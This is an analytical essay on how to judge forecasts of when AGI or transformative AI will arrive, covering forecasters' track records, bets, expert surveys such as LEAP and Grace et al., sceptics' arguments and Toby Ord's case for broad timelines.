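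Another sign is whether the forecasts move both ways. If Ann expected to lower her 60% next year whatever happened, she should lower it today. This test is easy to misapply, because her figure will fall in most possible futures even if she is honest. On the even spread above, she gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028. If it doesn't, 30 of her original 60 points remain out of a possible 70, so her probability for 2030 drops to 43%. The two cases average out to her original figure: 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 43% ≈ 60%. It is therefore normal for a date to slip a little while nothing happens, but Musk's dates have slipped by a year or more too many times, given how confident he was each time. The AI Futures Project does better on this test, since it pushed its dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026.

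The hardest test for a forecaster to meet is having made intermediate predictions that could have failed. As far as Greenblatt knew, Anthropic had made none for early 2026 apart from Amodei's remarks about code, so he had to invent some on its behalf. He adds that a missed milestone needn't lead to much longer timelines, because stronger evidence might point the other way. That is fair, but anyone can say it after a miss, so it is more convincing from someone who said beforehand how much the milestone would count.

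### Claims that settle well

The best examples in Taylor's collection are quite modest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median date for AI that can do his small business's taxes is 2028. It must chase receipts across different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority, all as well as a competent manager could in a week. This is far from a definition of AGI, but in 2028 he will be able to check whether AI can do it.

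Two other people agreed to bet $1,000 on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by December 31, 2030. "Interesting" is as vague as "AGI", so they named a mathematician as judge, who can settle the bet without a precise definition. After this year's results in mathematics, it would be surprising if he ruled that it hadn't.

Bets with unequal stakes also reveal something about how likely the bettors think an outcome is. Tamay Besiroglu, for example, bet the same mathematician, at 3 to 1 odds in his own favour, that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, at a cost of $100,000 or less each. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance is above 25%. If he loses, he will have been wrong, but people shouldn't conclude that he had been sure he would win.

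## Are claims that AI is decades away the real long-range forecasts?

Someone who predicts in December 2026 that transformative AI will arrive around 2060 is looking 34 years ahead. If forecasts made decades ahead deserve little weight, this one deserves less than a forecast for 2031. A defender of short timelines can therefore use the sceptical argument against long ones.

A sceptic who names a date like 2060 is making a long-range forecast. But many sceptics claim only that AI won't transform the world soon, and anyone can check that in 2031.

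| Claim made in December 2026 | When it could turn out true | When it could turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| AI will transform the world by the end of 2031 | Any day until then | End of 2031 |
| It won't do so by the end of 2031 | End of 2031 | Any day until then |
| It won't do so by the end of 2046 | End of 2046 | Any day until then |
| It will do so between 2050 and 2070 | 2050 to 2070 | Any day before 2050, or end of 2070 |

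The first two claims have the same range because each is the negation of the other. Only the last two are long-range forecasts by the ten-year threshold.

### The five-year claim inside a twenty-year one

Anyone who makes the third claim is also making the second, because if transformative AI doesn't arrive within 20 years, it doesn't arrive within five. So a person who thinks there is an 80% chance of no transformative AI within 20 years must think there is at least an 80% chance of none within five.

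How much more than 80% depends on how they spread the other 20% over the two decades. The simplest assumption is that the chance of arrival, *p*, is the same every year as long as it hasn't happened yet:

- (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.8, so p ≈ 1.1% a year
- over five years, 1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5.4%

A claim that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years doesn't establish how likely it is by 2031. If the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily, the chance over the first five years is about 1.4%. If the whole chance falls within those five years, it is 20%.

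In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming they do agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

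Multiplying the two answers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. At a constant yearly rate, that is about 1.6% a year and 8% over five years. The headline date of 2050 also moves, because 80% of 50% is only 40%. Even odds come in the late 2050s. (These figures combine medians from separate questions, so they may not match any one expert's view.)

The 8% five-year figure depends directly on what AI systems can do now, how fast they are improving and what might stop them. The late-2050s date also depends on decades of politics, economics and research that have not happened yet. The objection that nobody can forecast that far ahead therefore counts against the 2050s date but not the five-year figure.

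Waiting until 2031 won't do much to test the long-range part either. Suppose one person gives AGI even odds of arriving by 2045 and another gives it even odds by 2060, each assuming a constant yearly rate. Their chances for arrival by the end of 2031 are then about 17% and 10%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that favours the 2060 forecast by only 1.08 to 1.

### The case for expecting little change

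A sceptic can defend the claim that transformative AI won't arrive within five years without knowing anything about the 2050s. Most dramatic changes that people predict for the next five years don't happen, and AI has a history of failed claims that a breakthrough was imminent. A sceptic who knows this can reasonably doubt the latest claim before finding out what is wrong with it.

This is the sceptics' best argument, and it supports a low starting probability, though how low depends on the comparison. About 2% of Tetlock's nuclear cases and 10% of his border cases changed within five years. The 5.4% and 8% above fall between these rates, so they are reasonable starting points. But Tetlock deliberately chose things that change slowly, and AI isn't one of them.

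Yarrow Bouchard, a persistent critic of forecasts of near-term AGI, goes much further. In October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years, by late 2032, at well under 0.1%. The person who is 80% sure of no transformative AI in 20 years would give about 7.5% over the same seven years, at least 75 times as much. If the chance stayed at 0.1% every seven years, the cumulative chance would take nearly 5,000 years to reach 50%.

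Bouchard doesn't expect to wait that long, so the figure can't come from continuity alone. It comes from claims about the technology:

- Developers build benchmarks that current models can make progress on and that software can grade, so high scores exaggerate how intelligent the models are.
- Language models rely heavily on memorised examples and cope badly with new problems.
- Making the models larger brings diminishing returns, and data and money will run short.
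- AGI will therefore need a new approach that nobody has found, and seven years is too short to get from the discovery to a working system.

These are the right kind of reasons, because they concern the next few years and people can check them. Some now look weaker. In spring 2025 Bouchard pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy but on which the leading models scored below 5%. This year GPT-6 Astra did far better on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Bouchard also wrote in 2025 that language models had produced no new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

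One reader objected that language models were an obscure idea in 2018 and were passing doctoral exams seven years later. Bouchard correctly answered that those seven years had not produced AGI. But the objection only requires that the chance of an obscure idea leading to AGI within seven years be greater than one in a thousand, and the progress of language models is enough to show that.

If 2032 passes without transformative AI, that would do little to support such an extreme figure, because it would favor Bouchard's forecast over a forecast of 5% by odds of only 1.05 to 1.

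### What counts as continuity?

Expecting continuity can mean expecting the world to stay as it is or expecting it to keep changing at the present rate. These two expectations lead to the same forecast for a border that hasn't moved in 50 years, but to opposite forecasts for AI.

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, has some sympathy with people who distrust long chains of argument and want to see clear empirical trends, but he argues that this attitude now counts against the sceptics. He thinks it may have favoured long timelines ten years ago, when forecasts rested on intuition or on debatable comparisons between computers and brains. Forecasters now have measured trends, including METR's, and he puts particular weight on how much customers pay for AI. Schubert takes seriously the possibility that new technical obstacles or political intervention will break the trend.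 But he calls betting on a break "hardly a conservative position" and puts the burden of proof on those who expect one.

Bouchard replied in the comments that extending a trend without explaining what causes it is "mysticism". A driver who keeps pressing the accelerator will not pass the speed of light, and investors can't make money by assuming that a share will keep rising because it has risen for three years. He argued that revenue growth is compatible with an investment bubble, or with useful but narrow AI that never becomes AGI.

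The share example is weaker than it looks, because traders look for predictable rises in share prices and buy until those rises disappear, and nothing similar happens to the cost of solar panels. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts used only past costs and still showed no significant bias over ten years, so an unexplained trend is some evidence that the trend will continue. The car is a better example, because we know what will stop it accelerating and roughly at what speed. A sceptic about AI needs to identify a similar limit and explain why AI will reach it before becoming transformative.

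In the same exchange, a commenter, JoshYou, noted that Anthropic had just tripled its revenue in a quarter, a pace of about 80-fold a year, and was approaching $45 billion annualised in early May. He said it would be foolish to project that rate even to December, but wondered how long the company could keep growing at least tenfold a year. Another four months of tripling every quarter would have brought annualised revenue to about $195 billion. In September it was about $65 billion, a pace of roughly threefold a year since May.

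Bouchard was right that we can't trust such a trend just because it exists. Yet threefold growth is extraordinary, and JoshYou had thought it safe to predict that revenue would at least double each year. If the two leading companies' combined revenue of $100 billion tripled every year, it would reach $24 trillion in five years, not far short of the whole American economy today. Growth has to slow eventually. Schubert is right that very long timelines require a dramatic slowdown, but short timelines also require one, just later. The two sides disagree about whether AI will have transformed the economy before then, which revenue data can't settle.

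Some long timelines don't depend on a slowdown in AI. Schubert cites a survey that asked economists to assume that AI would outperform the best people at research, coding and leadership by 2030. They still projected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that an economist who thinks this could also expect AGI very soon. Kevin Kuruc added that growth without AI might be about 1.75% by then, so even 3.5% would mean that AI had doubled it. The 3.5% projection is a long-range forecast, since it looks 24 years ahead to the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Anyone who distrusts long-range forecasts has as much reason to distrust this one as any prediction of explosive growth.

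### A date of 2054 that failed in 2026

Claims that AI is decades away can rarely be checked yet, but one has already failed. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize ones was about 2054, Todd reports. OpenAI published its solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, 21 months later. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

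For the survey's previous wave, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked about 39 tasks, with around 250 people answering on each. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. Each person gave three dates, each with a probability. The team arrived at a date for each task by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50%.

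The researchers expected solving a Millennium problem to take 27 years, the longest wait for any of the tasks, which put the date at about 2050. Between the two waves, their forecast date moved about four years later, even though the event was then less than two years away.

A median of 2054 leaves room for an early arrival. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance over 30 years is about 2.3% a year, or 4% over the 21 months it took, though the researchers may have given the early years a higher chance. The LEAP panel's forecasts were closer. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. At a constant yearly chance, that is about 6% in the first year. The experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter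 of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

The 2054 forecast failed at near range, because the researchers had in effect said that AI probably wouldn't do this within two years, and it did. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to get it right, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The researchers would have been less wrong if they had said that they didn't know, even though "decades away" sounds like the cautious answer.

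Still, this is one task out of 39, and people are discussing it because the miss was so large. A fair assessment of the survey would cover every task, including any that arrived later than researchers expected. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. In 2023 the researchers expected it to be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't suggest that estimate is much too long.

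How much the miss should change someone's view of AGI depends partly on what they said beforehand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems would be the time to panic. He objects to people who now say that this was never in doubt and name some new test. He has a good case against anyone who accepted the old test, but people have been wrong about such tests before. Michael Goff, replying to Schubert, points out that researchers once thought a machine that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, which Deep Blue disproved in 1997. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software, so the recent proofs are better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's win was.

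The same surveys give a more systematic reason to distrust distant dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The answers should be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the dates for even odds were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The typical wait for the task milestone was also either 17 or 34 years, depending only on whether people supplied dates or probabilities. The 2047 date had been 2060 one year earlier.

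Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, though she thinks informed guesses are better than unstated ones. The forecasts also included some chance of an early arrival, since the curve that reached 50% in 2047 had reached 10% in 2027.

### Spreading the probability over many dates

If nobody can forecast AI decades ahead, one response is to stop choosing between short and long timelines. Toby Ord argues in an essay published by Forethought that people should instead hold "broad timelines", with their probability spread over many years. His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree about the date, and it would be arrogant to assume that one's own side sees more clearly than the other. His second is that many of the experts, including those known for short or long timelines, have very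 broad distributions.

Ord warns against two responses to uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. One is to pick the most convenient date because none has been ruled out, as a minister might. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much. He recommends preparing for an early arrival while also starting projects that take years to have much effect. A book, for example, needs about five years. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

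Broad timelines fit the poor record of long-range forecasting better than a confident date, whether 2028 or 2060. But the advice to spread probability widely leaves open how much of it belongs in the next five years. Suppose someone is sure only that AGI will take between one and 100 years. If they treat every year as equally likely, they give AGI about a 4% chance of arriving within five years. If they think it is as likely to take one to ten years as ten to 100, they give it a 35% chance. Ord's estimate of 1 in 5 is between the two, and only evidence about AI can justify choosing one of these figures over another.

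Averaging the experts' forecasts has a similar problem. The average of Bouchard's 0.1% and someone else's 50% is about 25%, almost the same as if Bouchard had said zero. The result depends mainly on how many people with short timelines one includes.

One reader complained that Ord's milestones, such as AI that could take over the world, are so vague that people will argue for years about whether they have been passed. Ord replied that a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, may depend on how hard the last 1% is, which isn't what matters for planning. That is a fair defence for planning purposes, but the vagueness makes his 2038 median hard to score.

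The main objection came from a reader who agreed with Ord about the uncertainty but thought most people in the field should concentrate on short timelines. He put the odds that AI research would be fully automated within five years at about even. He argued that work aimed at an early arrival has more effect because fewer people are doing it, the world will have changed less by then, and an early arrival is more dangerous. Such work would also remain fairly useful if AI came late, whereas plans made for the 2040s would be little help in 2029. Someone could accept these reasons and still think that transformative AI will probably arrive after 2040, because they are mostly about where effort does the most good.
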